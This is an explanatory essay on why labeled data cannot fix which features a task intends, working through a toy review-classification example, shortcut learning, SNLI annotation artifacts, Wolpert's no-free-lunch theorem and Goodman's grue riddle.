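# Why labeled data alone cannot determine which features a task intends

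## Labels, features and decision rules

A labeled dataset is a collection of examples in which each input comes with an answer, its label. The input might be a photograph labeled "cat" or "not cat", or a restaurant review labeled "positive" or "negative". Engineers use these datasets to build systems they could not write by hand, since nobody can list all the ways a photograph can show a cat. The examples take the place of explicit instructions, but they can be compatible with several incompatible rules, a situation philosophers call underdetermination. This is also a practical problem in machine learning, where systems with high test scores have often turned out to depend on something other than what their builders intended.

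Supervised learning is learning from labeled data, and it is called classification when the labels are separate categories. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) describes training as scoring a system's outputs against the correct labels and adjusting the system's internal parameters to shrink the gap. The aim is accurate prediction on inputs outside the training data. Rothschild argues that this mechanism underlies a surprisingly wide range of current AI, including large language models, and that the labels need not come from a human annotator because they can often be computed from the data.

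Training produces a decision rule, a function that assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs outside the dataset. A feature is any property of an input that a rule can use, such as the presence of a certain word. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) represents an input as a list with one entry per feature, 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. If there are *d* features, a decision rule is a function from {0,1}^*d* to the set of labels. This notation is convenient for small cases, but real inputs have too many features to list in practice.

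The standard way to check the rule is to split the data, train on one part (the training set) and measure accuracy on the other (the test set). Hardt (2025) calls this "one simple trick" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The split is usually random, so both parts come from the same source and contain the same kinds of example in about the same proportions. This method catches a system that has merely memorized its training examples, but not a mistaken rule that works equally well in both parts.

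### Eight reviews, four labels

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose that every review is a single short sentence with three yes/no features. A is 1 if the adjective is "good" and 0 if it is "bad". N is 1 if the sentence negates the adjective and 0 otherwise. P is 1 if the review is about pizza and 0 if it is about sushi. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible reviews, and the dataset has labels for four of them.

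| Review | (A,N,P) | Label in the dataset | Sentiment rule | Pizza rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pizza was good. | (1,0,1) | positive | positive | positive |
| The sushi was bad. | (0,0,0) | negative | negative | negative |
| The sushi was not good. | (1,1,0) | negative | negative | negative |
| The pizza was not bad. | (0,1,1) | positive | positive | positive |
| The sushi was good. | (1,0,0) | none | positive | negative |
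| The pizza was bad. | (0,0,1) | none | negative | positive |
| The pizza was not good. | (1,1,1) | none | negative | positive |
| The sushi was not bad. | (0,1,0) | none | positive | negative |

The sentiment rule is "positive if exactly one of A and N holds". Under this rule, "good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. In ordinary English "not bad" can be lukewarm, but this task counts it as positive. The pizza rule is "positive if the review is about pizza", and it ignores the adjective and the negation. Both are among the sixteen rules that get all four labels right.

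The two rules agree on the four labeled reviews because of a coincidence in the data. In each of these reviews, P is 1 when exactly one of A and N is 1, and 0 otherwise, so both rules give the same answer. In the other four reviews this pattern doesn't hold, and the rules disagree on every one. If the people who set the task meant sentiment, a system that learned the pizza rule would get all the labeled reviews right but all the others wrong.

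A test set from the same source would not distinguish the two rules. If the reviews come from a website where only these four sentences ever appear, the support of that source (the set of inputs it can produce with non-zero probability) is just the four labeled reviews. A researcher could collect ten thousand more and hold half back for testing, and both rules would score 100 percent.

Of the two labeled reviews with "good", one is positive and one is negative. The same is true of the two with "bad", and of the negated and the plain reviews. Neither A nor N alone therefore helps a learner predict the label. The only feature in the dataset that correlates with the label on its own is P, which predicts it perfectly even though a reader would call P irrelevant.

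The example is adapted from *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022). The paper's sentences have the same three parts, and a number α between −1 and 1 controls how strongly pizza goes with praise and sushi with complaint. At α = 0, the dish and the sentiment are unrelated. The four labeled reviews correspond to the extreme case, α = 1, which is easier to reason about but has a stronger correlation than most real data.

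Trained systems do learn unintended rules that fit their labels. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position rather than shape. Geirhos and colleagues count at least three rules that fit the original pictures (by shape, by position, and by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller) and point out that no test on similar pictures can tell them apart. They add that a convolutional network, a type built to process images, could not have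 learned the position rule because of its design. The data therefore fit several rules, and the design of the network determined that it learned an unintended one.

This line of work also uses the terms "intended feature" and "shortcut". An intended feature is one that the people who set the task want the answer to depend on, such as shape here. A shortcut is a feature or rule that fits the dataset's labels but is not what those people intended. Both definitions depend on someone's intention, which the dataset does not record. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though they think people often have firm expectations about it.

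### Which label, and which features

Knowing which label is right for an example is different from knowing which features make it right. A person who labels reviews by sentiment and a person who labels any review mentioning pizza as positive would both call "The pizza was good" positive. Their agreement on the label is useful, but checking it repeatedly won't show which features make it right.

Geirhos and colleagues report a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could make a reasonable guess from that hospital's overall rate of pneumonia. More careful diagnoses in the training labels would not have helped, because the token would have predicted those too. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder,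 Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives an illustrative example for text, in which a classifier of clinical notes uses formatting markers that vary between hospitals and is less accurate at sites outside the training data.

### Natural language inference and SNLI

The best-documented example in language research comes from natural language inference (NLI). Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the task is to decide how they are related. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it cannot be, and "neutral" if it might or might not be. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) gives three examples with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool". The label is entailment if the premise is that two boys are swimming in the pool, neutral if it is that two girls are playing basketball, and contradiction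 if it is that two women are swimming in the pool. The hypothesis is the same in all three, so on its own it should not determine the label.

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI, made the task popular with people who train neural networks. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 sentence pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as comparable resources. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw captions of photographs without the photographs. For each caption they wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The original caption served as the premise and the new ones as hypotheses. The team set aside 10,000 pairs for development and 10,000 for testing, and kept all pairs with the same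 original caption in the same part of the split.

Bowman and colleagues checked the labels for roughly a tenth of the pairs by asking four more workers to label each one. At least three of the five judgments agreed for 98 percent of these pairs, and the majority label matched the one the hypothesis writer intended 91 percent of the time. These results are good evidence about which label is right, but the procedure did not collect the additional workers' reasons for their choices.

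In 2018 three groups of researchers independently trained classifiers on the hypotheses without the premises. Always guessing the most common label is correct for 34.3 percent of the SNLI test pairs. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reported 67.0 percent accuracy with hypotheses alone, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reported 69.0 percent, and Tsuchiya reported 63.3 percent. Individual words in the hypotheses often indicated the label.

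Gururangan and colleagues trace the clues to the habits of people writing quickly. A worker who needs a false caption for a photo of some activity can write that the person is sleeping, or add "nobody" or "no". A worker who needs a true caption can safely replace "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their sample true caption was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment. Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns annotation artifacts. The rest of this report uses "artifact" more broadly, for any correlation between a feature and the label that comes from how the data were made and not from the task.

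Not every dataset had the problem. Poliak and colleagues tested ten, and the hypothesis-only model clearly beat guessing the most common label on six. Tsuchiya found no advantage on SICK, a smaller dataset whose sentences were produced by hand-crafted rewriting rules rather than written freely, and suspected that this difference was the reason. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same kind of result for hypotheses written by language models. One classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 72 percent on SNLI and 88 percent on hypotheses from GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-4's hypotheses contain many of the same artifacts as those written by SNLI's human workers.

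The existence of a shortcut does not prove that systems given both sentences use it. Gururangan and colleagues sorted the test pairs by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled them correctly. The strongest full system they tried scored 93.4 percent on the pairs the classifier got right and 72.7 percent on the rest. This gap suggests that the system used the shortcut, but the second group may simply contain harder sentences. Tsuchiya tested this more directly by training networks on complete pairs and then replacing every word of the premises with a blank symbol. One network still scored 66.0 percent on the pairs that his hypothesis-only model had classified correctly, where guessing would give about 37 percent. This shows that the network had learned to answer without the premise, but the score does not measure how much it relied on the hypothesis in normal use, because it had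 never seen blank premises before.

Hypothesis-only rules fit about two thirds of the SNLI labels, whereas the rules for the pizza reviews fit all of them. But the two cases are similar in structure, because, as Gururangan and colleagues note, artifacts do not make the label of any particular example incorrect. "The man is sleeping" really does contradict a caption in which he inspects a uniform. The problem is the mixture of examples, and one can only identify it as a problem with some idea of what the task was supposed to test.

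It is not always obvious which features a task intends. Poliak and colleagues found hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which their model could judge correctly without the premise because experts generally are sentient. They thought this differed from exploiting a worker's fondness for the word "sleeping" and was not strictly wrong, though it left out the part of the task that interested them. Gardner and colleagues note that researchers typically don't specify how to tell a spurious correlation from a legitimate one.

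If the labels in the eight-review task were 1 and 0 instead of "positive" and "negative", the four labeled reviews could just as well belong to someone who wants to sort reviews by dish. For that person, the pizza rule is the intended one and the sentiment rule is the shortcut, even though the sentences and labels are the same. Something other than the labels must therefore determine which rule is intended.

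## Why many decision rules fit the same labels

The number sixteen in the pizza example comes from a counting argument that applies to any labeled dataset. With *d* yes/no features there are 2^*d* possible inputs, so three features give eight possible reviews. A decision rule can give each input either of two labels, regardless of how it labels the others, so there are 2^(2^*d*) possible rules, or 2^8 = 256 for the reviews. Labeling a new input eliminates the half of the remaining rules that give it the other label, but doesn't restrict how the rest label other inputs. After *n* distinct inputs are labeled, 2^(2^*d* − *n*) rules still fit, which for the four labeled reviews is 2^(8 − 4) = 16.

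The sixteen surviving rules split evenly on each of the four unlabeled reviews. For example, eight label "The sushi was good" positive and eight label it negative. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a case of the same size, predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, color and smell. After six of the eight possible bowls are labeled, four rules still fit, one for each way of labeling the last two.

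The premise most open to challenge is that a rule can assign each label independently of the others. This allows rules nobody would think of, such as one that follows sentiment everywhere except in "The sushi was not bad". Nelson Goodman's "grue" is the best-known rule of this kind. One may well want to discard such rules, but the four labels don't justify doing so, because the odd rule fits them as well as the plain one does. The argument also requires a rule to match every label. Allowing a few mismatches to account for annotators' mistakes would only increase the number of rules that fit.

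Each added yes/no feature doubles the number of possible inputs. Ten features give 1,024 inputs, so labels for 1,000 of them leave 24 unlabeled and 2^24 rules, almost 17 million, that fit the labels. Twenty features give 1,048,576 inputs, almost twice the number of sentence pairs in SNLI, so a dataset the size of SNLI could not cover them all even if no two of its examples were alike. English text has far more than twenty features if the presence of each word counts as one. Bell and Wang (2026) say in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions perfectly fit a fixed training set, which is correct when a feature such as brightness can take any value in a range.

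The same number of rules fit the labels whatever the reason an input is unlabeled, but the reason determines what anyone can do about it. Underdetermination is mildest when it arises only because the sample is finite. It is more serious when the data source never produces cases that would separate two rules, and most serious when two features coincide on every possible input.

### A finite sample

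Suppose the review website publishes all eight sentences equally often, and the researcher happened to collect only the four in the dataset. The sentiment rule and the pizza rule then disagree on half of what the site publishes. Each further review has an even chance of telling the two rules apart, so the chance that ten further reviews all fail to do so is 1 in 1,024. An ordinary test set would expose the pizza rule even if the researcher didn't suspect it, because the rule would score about 50 percent.

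Rare exceptions take more data to find. If one review in a thousand broke the link between dish and sentiment, the researcher would need about 700 more reviews for an even chance of seeing one. Meanwhile, the pizza rule would score about 99.9 percent on a typical test set, and few people would investigate the remaining 0.1 percent. With enough reviews, though, the researcher would eventually see evidence against the rule.

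### Cases that the source never produces

If the website only ever publishes the four labeled sentences, collecting more of its reviews doesn't rule out any more rules. When a source can produce only *s* distinct inputs, at least 2^(2^*d* − *s*) rules fit the labels, however many examples we collect. Here *s* = 4, so at least sixteen rules always fit.

Rare and impossible cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because a finite sample may contain no examples of either. A researcher who has seen 10,000 reviews without one exception can be about 95 percent confident that exceptions make up less than 3 in 10,000 of the site's reviews. The sample doesn't show that exceptions never occur, or how often they occur elsewhere.

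Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to perform a task as desired. Birds in photographs usually appear in natural surroundings, so a system can often label them correctly from the background. A system that must also recognize birds in street scenes has to rely on shape. If shape and background predict the training labels equally well, the data provide no reason to prefer shape. Shape is not always the better choice, and Teney and colleagues point out that color or texture would be a sensible priority for traffic signs or some medical images. They conclude that, without further assumptions, accuracy on data from the same source as the training set can't identify the model that will do best on other data.

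Such alternatives also appear in trained networks. Researchers trained several networks on the same data to answer questions about photographs, with a penalty that pushed the networks to depend on different features. Three of them gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions but relied on different visual clues.

### Features that coincide on every possible input

Suppose the inputs are triangles, labeled 1 if they have three equal sides and 0 otherwise. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so even labels for every possible triangle would not show whether the task is about sides or angles.

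On triangles, "equal sides" and "equal angles" describe the same decision rule, because they agree on the label of every triangle. Once every triangle has a label, the counting argument correctly leaves one rule, but the labels still don't determine which feature was intended. This doesn't affect any answer about triangles, but it matters when someone applies the system to four-sided figures. A rhombus has four equal sides but can have unequal angles, and a rectangle has four equal angles but can have unequal sides. The label of one rhombus that isn't a square would show which of the two features was intended.

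The usual way to find out which of two features matters is to change one and keep the other fixed. This is impossible with equal sides and equal angles in a triangle, because the side lengths determine the angles. Three equal rods joined at their ends make a rigid triangle, whereas four make a frame that can lean from a square into a rhombus, which changes the angles but keeps the sides equal.

In all eight possible reviews, feature A also coincides with the adjective having four letters, because "good" has four letters and "bad" has three. Sentiment labels for all eight would refute the pizza rule, but they would not show whether the task depends on the adjective's meaning or its length. A label for "The pizza was poor" would distinguish the two, because "poor" has four letters and a negative meaning. That sentence is not among the eight, so someone would first have to decide that reviews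 with other adjectives belong to the task.

### Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a limit on how much the choice of learning algorithm can help in finding the right rule among those that fit. Loosely, for any two algorithms, there are "as many" possible true rules for which the first has lower expected error outside the training data as there are for which the second does.

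A learning algorithm is a function that takes a labeled sample and returns a decision rule. Its off-training-set error is the share of inputs outside the sample that the returned rule labels incorrectly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald begin with the case where each input has one correct label. If the set of inputs is finite, there are two possible labels, and the sample omits at least one input, then every learning algorithm has an average off-training-set error of exactly 1/2 over all possible true rules, with each rule counted equally.

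Wolpert's own version allows the correct label to depend partly on chance, so that each input *x* has some probability *p*(*x*) of having label 1. Sterkenburg and Grünwald restate it as follows. For every distribution over inputs and every learning algorithm *A*,

E_*U* E_*S* [ *L*(*A*(*S*)) ] = 1/2.

Here *S* is the random training sample, *A*(*S*) is the rule the algorithm returns, and *L* is the probability that this rule errs on an input drawn from outside *S*. E_*U* is the average when each input's *p*(*x*) is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

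We can use the sixteen rules to check the simpler version. Suppose an algorithm receives the four labeled reviews and returns the sentiment rule, while the true rule could be any of the sixteen.

| Unlabeled reviews labeled incorrectly | Number of possible true rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 |

The errors total 32 over the sixteen possible true rules, an average of two errors on the four unlabeled reviews, or an error rate of 1/2. An algorithm that returns the pizza rule has the same table, and so does one that fills in the four missing labels by tossing a coin and keeping the results. The theorem averages over all 256 rules, which form sixteen groups of sixteen, one for each way of labeling the four sampled reviews. The average error rate is 1/2 in every group, so it is also 1/2 overall.

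Wolpert applies the theorem to cross-validation, which trains several candidate algorithms on part of the data, tests them on the rest and keeps the one with the lowest error. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the highest error. By the theorem, the two methods do equally well outside the training data on average across all possible true rules. Suppose the candidates for the review task are an algorithm that always returns the pizza rule and one that always returns its reverse, "positive if the review is about sushi". Cross-validation keeps the pizza rule, which gets all four labeled reviews right, and anti-cross-validation keeps the sushi rule, which gets them all wrong. If the true rule is sentiment, the sushi rule gets all four unlabeled reviews right and the pizza rule gets them all wrong. Other true rules favor the pizza rule by the same amount, so the two rules do equally well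 on average.

The result depends on how one scores mistakes. It holds for zero-one loss, which counts a wrong label as 1 and a right one as 0. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that some algorithms have an advantage under other measures, such as squared error. For example, if an answer may be any number between 0 and 1, always answering 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4, while guessing 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 1/2. In *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz considers the strong version's condition on the loss arguably too demanding, though two-label classification with zero-one loss meets it.

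### Guarantees relative to a class of rules

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the theorem implies no learning algorithm is better than any other only if all possible true rules are counted equally. Under that weighting, the labels of unseen inputs behave like independent coin tosses, so past data carry no information about them. All algorithms are then equally good because learning is impossible. They see no reason to think that our world is like this.

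In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) agrees that the theorems are not an argument for weighting all possible true rules equally, and he uses the equal weighting as a mathematical tool. But he adds that rejecting it isn't enough to justify an algorithm. Someone who believes that some true rules are more likely than others must also argue that their preferred algorithm does well on the more likely ones.

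One popular candidate is a preference for simplicity. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) defends a weighting based on Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Wolpert replies that this weighting is a particular assumption about which rules are likely, so it is consistent with his theorem. A preference for simplicity might not help with the reviews anyway, since the pizza rule uses one feature and the sentiment rule uses two.

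Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker statement that needs no averaging. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. For example, an algorithm that learns the pizza rule from the four labels fails completely on the other reviews if the task is sentiment, and one that learns the sentiment rule fails completely if the task is to sort by dish. The argument about intended features requires only this weaker statement, so objections to the equal weighting do not undermine the argument.

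The weaker statement is also compatible with the mathematical guarantees that learning theorists have proved for standard methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many of these methods take two inputs, the data and a class of rules that someone has chosen. Empirical risk minimization, for example, returns the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. If the class *F* contains |*F*| rules and the *n* examples are independent draws from one source, the expected error of the returned rule exceeds that of the best rule in *F* by at most

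√( ln |*F*| / 2*n* ).

Error here means the probability of a mistake on a new draw from the same source. The reverse method, which returns the rule with the most mistakes, approaches the worst rule in the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore think it is misleading to call the two methods equally justified.

The bound depends heavily on the size of the class. Suppose there are twenty yes/no features and a two-label sample as large as SNLI. If the class contains only the forty rules that follow a single feature or its reverse, the bound is about 0.002, so the method will do almost as well as the best of the forty, though even that rule may be poor. If the class contains every possible rule, the bound is about 0.8, which is useless because random guessing has an error of only 0.5.

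Which rule fits the labeled reviews depends on which class of rules is allowed. Suppose someone allows only rules that don't use the dish. There are sixteen of these, because each of the four combinations of A and N can have either label. The labeled reviews cover all four combinations, so exactly one rule in the class fits, and it is the sentiment rule. If someone instead allows only rules that follow one feature or its reverse, exactly one rule fits the same four labels, but it is the pizza rule. Restrictions like these are common in practice, and Bell and Wang describe developers who informally require that a learned function rely only on certain features. In their view, which correlations a model should use depends on the developer's intent.

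The guarantee also applies only to sentences from the same source as the training data. On the website that publishes only four sentences, the pizza rule makes no mistakes, so an algorithm that returns it satisfies the bound. The bound does not cover "The sushi was good", because the website never publishes that sentence.

Wolpert has a further objection to such guarantees. Many of them hold the true rule fixed and average over the datasets that might have come up, whereas a researcher has one dataset and doesn't know the true rule. He argues that applying these results to the researcher's situation requires an assumption about which true rules are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply, in effect, that the guarantee is useful to anyone with reason to believe that the class contains a good rule. They accept that this belief needs separate justification. On either view, a researcher needs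 an assumption that the labels don't supply. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that neural networks are a harder case, because a large network can represent so many rules that choosing this class assumes little about the true rule, and much of the selection among those rules happens through the training procedure.

### Collecting more data

A common reply is that the dataset is too small, and more labels do help in the running example. Adding "The sushi was good" with the label positive refutes the pizza rule and seven others, leaving eight. Labels for the remaining three reviews would leave only the sentiment rule.

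But the researcher had to go beyond the website to get that sentence, and did so because they suspected that the labels might correlate with the dish. Someone who knew that the task was judging sentiment, not sorting by dish, also had to label the sentence. Geirhos and colleagues could test whether their network used position to tell stars from moons because they had arranged the positions themselves.

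The pizza rule is unusually easy to rule out because it disagrees with the sentiment rule on all four missing reviews, so a label for any one of them would be enough. The rule that follows sentiment except in "The sushi was not bad" also fits the new label, and only a label for that review can refute it. When two rules differ on so few examples, a researcher who doesn't know which ones may add a lot of data without telling the rules apart.

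A researcher can sample at random from all possible inputs without first suspecting which features might be confused. With eight equally likely reviews, it takes about 22 draws on average to see every one. With twenty yes-or-no features, it takes about 15 million draws to see every combination, and most random combinations of words are not sentences that anyone could label. Random sampling also cannot distinguish equal sides from equal angles if the researcher samples only triangles, because a triangle with equal sides always has equal angles.

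The method of Teney and colleagues reduces the need to suspect particular features in advance, because its penalty pushes networks to differ without anyone specifying how. A researcher could then look for inputs on which the networks disagree and ask people to label those. But the method still needs outside knowledge. Teney and colleagues use unlabeled images, ideally including the kind the system will meet in use, to keep the networks from differing only on meaningless inputs. After training, someone must still choose among the networks, for instance with labeled data from a different source or expert knowledge of the task.

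## Goodman's riddle and grue-like rules

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known argument that the same evidence can support incompatible generalizations. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he calls the problem the new riddle of induction, where induction means reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The old riddle is David Hume's point that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. Goodman accepts this and asks why people treat some predictions as legitimate and others as absurd when the evidence fits both. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, finds the new riddle more disturbing than the old one because it means we can't explain our own assumptions.

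### Grue and bleen

In Goodman's example, an emerald is "grue" if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. If every emerald examined so far has been green, then each of them is also grue, because *t* is still in the future. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colors for every emerald that nobody examines before *t*. The second statement could be true without any emerald changing color, as long as people examined all the green emeralds before *t* and the rest were blue.

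Goodman argues that we cannot rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a time and that of "green" does not. He introduces a second word, "bleen". An emerald is bleen if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic color words would have to define green as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise", so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time.

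Goodman calls a predicate "projectible" if its observed instances support applying it to unobserved cases, as with green but not grue. Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that this only names the solution until someone can say independently what makes a predicate projectible.

### The pizza rule in two vocabularies

A grue-like decision rule agrees with the expected rule on all the observed inputs and differs from it on others. The pizza rule is grue-like because it matches the sentiment rule on the four labeled reviews and gives the opposite label on the rest.

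Call a review "praise" if exactly one of A and N holds, and "observed" if it is one of the four labeled reviews. We can define any one of "praise", "pizza" and "observed" using the other two, so the form of each rule depends on which two we start with.

| Basic words | Sentiment rule | Pizza rule |
|---|---|---|
| praise, observed | positive if praise | positive if praise and observed, or neither |
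| pizza, observed | positive if pizza and observed, or neither | positive if pizza |
| praise, pizza | positive if praise | positive if pizza |

The pizza rule looks like grue in the first vocabulary, and the sentiment rule looks like grue in the second. A rule can pick out the observed reviews without mentioning the dataset, because they are exactly the reviews that praise pizza or complain about sushi. This answers the objection that "observed" describes the researcher's records and has no place in a rule about sentences.

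In ordinary English, though, the pizza rule is not odd. "Pizza" is a common word for a familiar thing, and people project it all the time, for instance when they expect to enjoy pizza at a new restaurant because they enjoyed it at the last three. Many other shortcuts also rely on simple properties that anyone can recognize, such as a picture's position, a metal token on an X-ray or the word "sleeping". A doctor who knew how common pneumonia was at a certain hospital could reasonably use the token as evidence there. Like grue, these shortcuts fit the observed cases and fail elsewhere, but they are not the contrived predicates that Goodman's readers want to exclude.

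Many answers to Goodman's riddle exclude contrived predicates. Of the sixteen rules that fit the four labels, only four depend only on dish and sentiment. One labels a review positive if it is praise, another if it is about pizza, a third if it is both, and the fourth if it is at least one of the two. Each of the other twelve gives different labels to two reviews with the same dish and sentiment, for example by calling "The sushi was good" positive and "The sushi was not bad" negative. A ban on contrived rules might remove those twelve, but it would leave the rule that labels a review positive if it is about pizza.

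The answers to the riddle also address different questions. We can ask which generalization about emeralds is true, since an unexamined emerald has some color, or which is useful, meaning that it predicts well in the cases someone will meet. For a labeling task, we can also ask which rule the people who set the task intended. Sometimes their intention determines which label is correct. The correct label for "The sushi was good" depends on whether the task is about sentiment or dishes. But whether a patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on what the dataset's designers intended.

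### Entrenchment

Goodman's answer is that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have often used "green" in successful predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". He breaks the symmetry by appealing to this history instead of to the form of the definitions. Buckner describes the conclusion as somewhat pessimistic, because for all we know the history could have gone differently.

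Scorzato doubts that anyone can measure entrenchment. It is unclear when two past uses count as uses of the same hypothesis, or whether an experiment repeated thousands of times a day at home counts as much as one that took physicists at CERN twenty years to prepare. He also thinks entrenchment gives the wrong answer in some clear cases. An old theory with many ad hoc corrections has a longer record than a simple and accurate new one, but scientists would rightly choose the new one.

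Entrenchment counts against the twelve contrived rules for the reviews, but it does not clearly favor sentiment over pizza, since both are familiar ways to sort reviews. The labels "positive" and "negative" would help, because people have long used these words for sentiment, but the labels 1 and 0 would not. Entrenchment can therefore point to the intended rule when the people who set the task use customary categories and the learner knows which custom they are following.

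Goodman (1984) wrote that a valid inductive argument can have true premises and a false conclusion. In his view, validity depends on certain formal relationships among the sentences and on "right categorization", so an induction that uses the wrong categories is invalid even if its conclusion is true.

### Natural kinds and causes

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connects the riddle to people's "innate flair" for natural kinds, which are roughly groups of things that really belong together. Green emeralds strike us as similar to one another in a way that grue emeralds do not. Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Quine says that natural selection presumably produced this sense of similarity, to the extent that it fits the regularities of nature well enough for us to make simple predictions with reasonable success. He adds that it changes as a person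 matures, and that science eventually replaces it with theory-based standards of similarity.

Noticing green things was more useful to our ancestors than tracking grue ones would have been, so we have some reason to trust the habit. That reason is weaker for categories that made no difference to survival. Scorzato objects that it is hard to say why "quark", a central concept of modern physics, is more natural than many grue-like concepts. He also points out that someone can build an accurate but implausible theory entirely from natural kinds, by stating a crude general law and adding a long list of exceptions.

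A shared sense of similarity can still help identify the intended rule. If the people who label photographs and the people who use the system both see birds as a single kind of thing, they will probably agree on how to label a bird photographed in an unfamiliar street. But our sense of similarity doesn't always favor the intended feature. If that feature is sentiment, for example, "The pizza was good" looks more like "The pizza was bad" than like "The sushi was not bad", which has the same sentiment but a different dish and adjective.

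A different reply appeals to causes. In *The Problem of Grue Isn't*, Briggs (2015) argues that we expect new emeralds to be green because we expect whatever makes emeralds green to stay the same. We know of no cause that would make them blue on a certain date. His example of autumn leaves shows that a rule with a date in it can be reasonable, since we know of causes that turn leaves from green to red.

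Causal knowledge helps to find the true rule, but expecting a cause to persist is itself an induction. A defender of grue could propose a cause that makes emeralds green if people examine them before *t* and blue otherwise, and the observed emeralds would fit that proposal too. Briggs can reply that we have no independent evidence for such a cause. For the reviews, the relevant cause is whatever led the annotators to write "positive", and the four labels are compatible with that cause being either sentiment or dish.

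### Simplicity and the choice of language

Goodman's symmetry is also a problem for the common first reaction that grue is needlessly complicated, because a hypothesis that takes one word in English may take a whole clause in the language of grue and bleen.

Scorzato describes a more general trick. Any theory, however complicated, can be written as the single short assumption Ξ = 0 if we define a new symbol Ξ to equal 0 exactly when the theory is true. We can do this with any of the sixteen rules, for example by setting Ξ to 0 when every review's label matches the rule and to 1 otherwise. Counting hypotheses, or the types of thing that exist according to a theory, doesn't avoid the problem, since a new word can also combine several types into one.

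Results from computational complexity theory, the study of the resources that computations need, limit how much the language can matter. If *K*₁(*x*) and *K*₂(*x*) are the Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x* (its shortest program length) in two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant *c* such that

|*K*₁(*x*) − *K*₂(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every object *x*.

The constant is the length of a translator between the languages, which a programmer has to write only once. Similarly, people who speak the language of grue and bleen can define "green" once and then use it as often as they like. As hypotheses become longer, the choice of basic color words makes less difference to their relative length. The exception is when two languages differ in what they can express, because a short description in one may then have only a very long equivalent in the other.

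For small problems, the constant can be larger than any difference in length between rules. Any rule for the eight reviews can be written as a list of eight labels, so the difference in length between the sentiment rule and the pizza rule is tiny compared with the length of a translator. The result therefore doesn't establish which of the two rules is simpler.

For large problems, measuring simplicity by program length may favor the wrong rule. In the experiment with stars and moons, a program that checks which corner of the picture contains the shape is presumably much shorter than one that recognizes the shape. If the difference is larger than the length of a translator between two programming languages, position is simpler in both languages, even though the task was about shape. Making simplicity less dependent on language therefore doesn't make it a better guide to intention. Simplicity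 can lead to the true rule if the world happens to be simple in the relevant way, but that is a further assumption. Which kinds of simple rules trained networks tend to learn is a separate, experimental question.

### Scorzato's proposal

Scorzato tries to repair simplicity by tying it to measurement. In his account, a scientific model may use concepts that nobody can measure, such as the quark wave function, but it must include a list of the quantities assumed to be directly measurable and the precision of each measurement. His main postulate is that a single direct measurement always gives a central value and a convex region of uncertainty around it, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. For example, a single thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 °C, but it can't be "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C".

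Suppose someone examines a newly found emerald close to *t*, using a clock that may be wrong by an hour. They find that the stone is green and that the time is within an hour of *t*, before or after. On a chart of color against time, this result is one connected box. On a chart of grue and bleen against time, it is two separate pieces, because a green stone is grue before *t* and bleen after. Grue is therefore calculated from a color and a time rather than measured directly.

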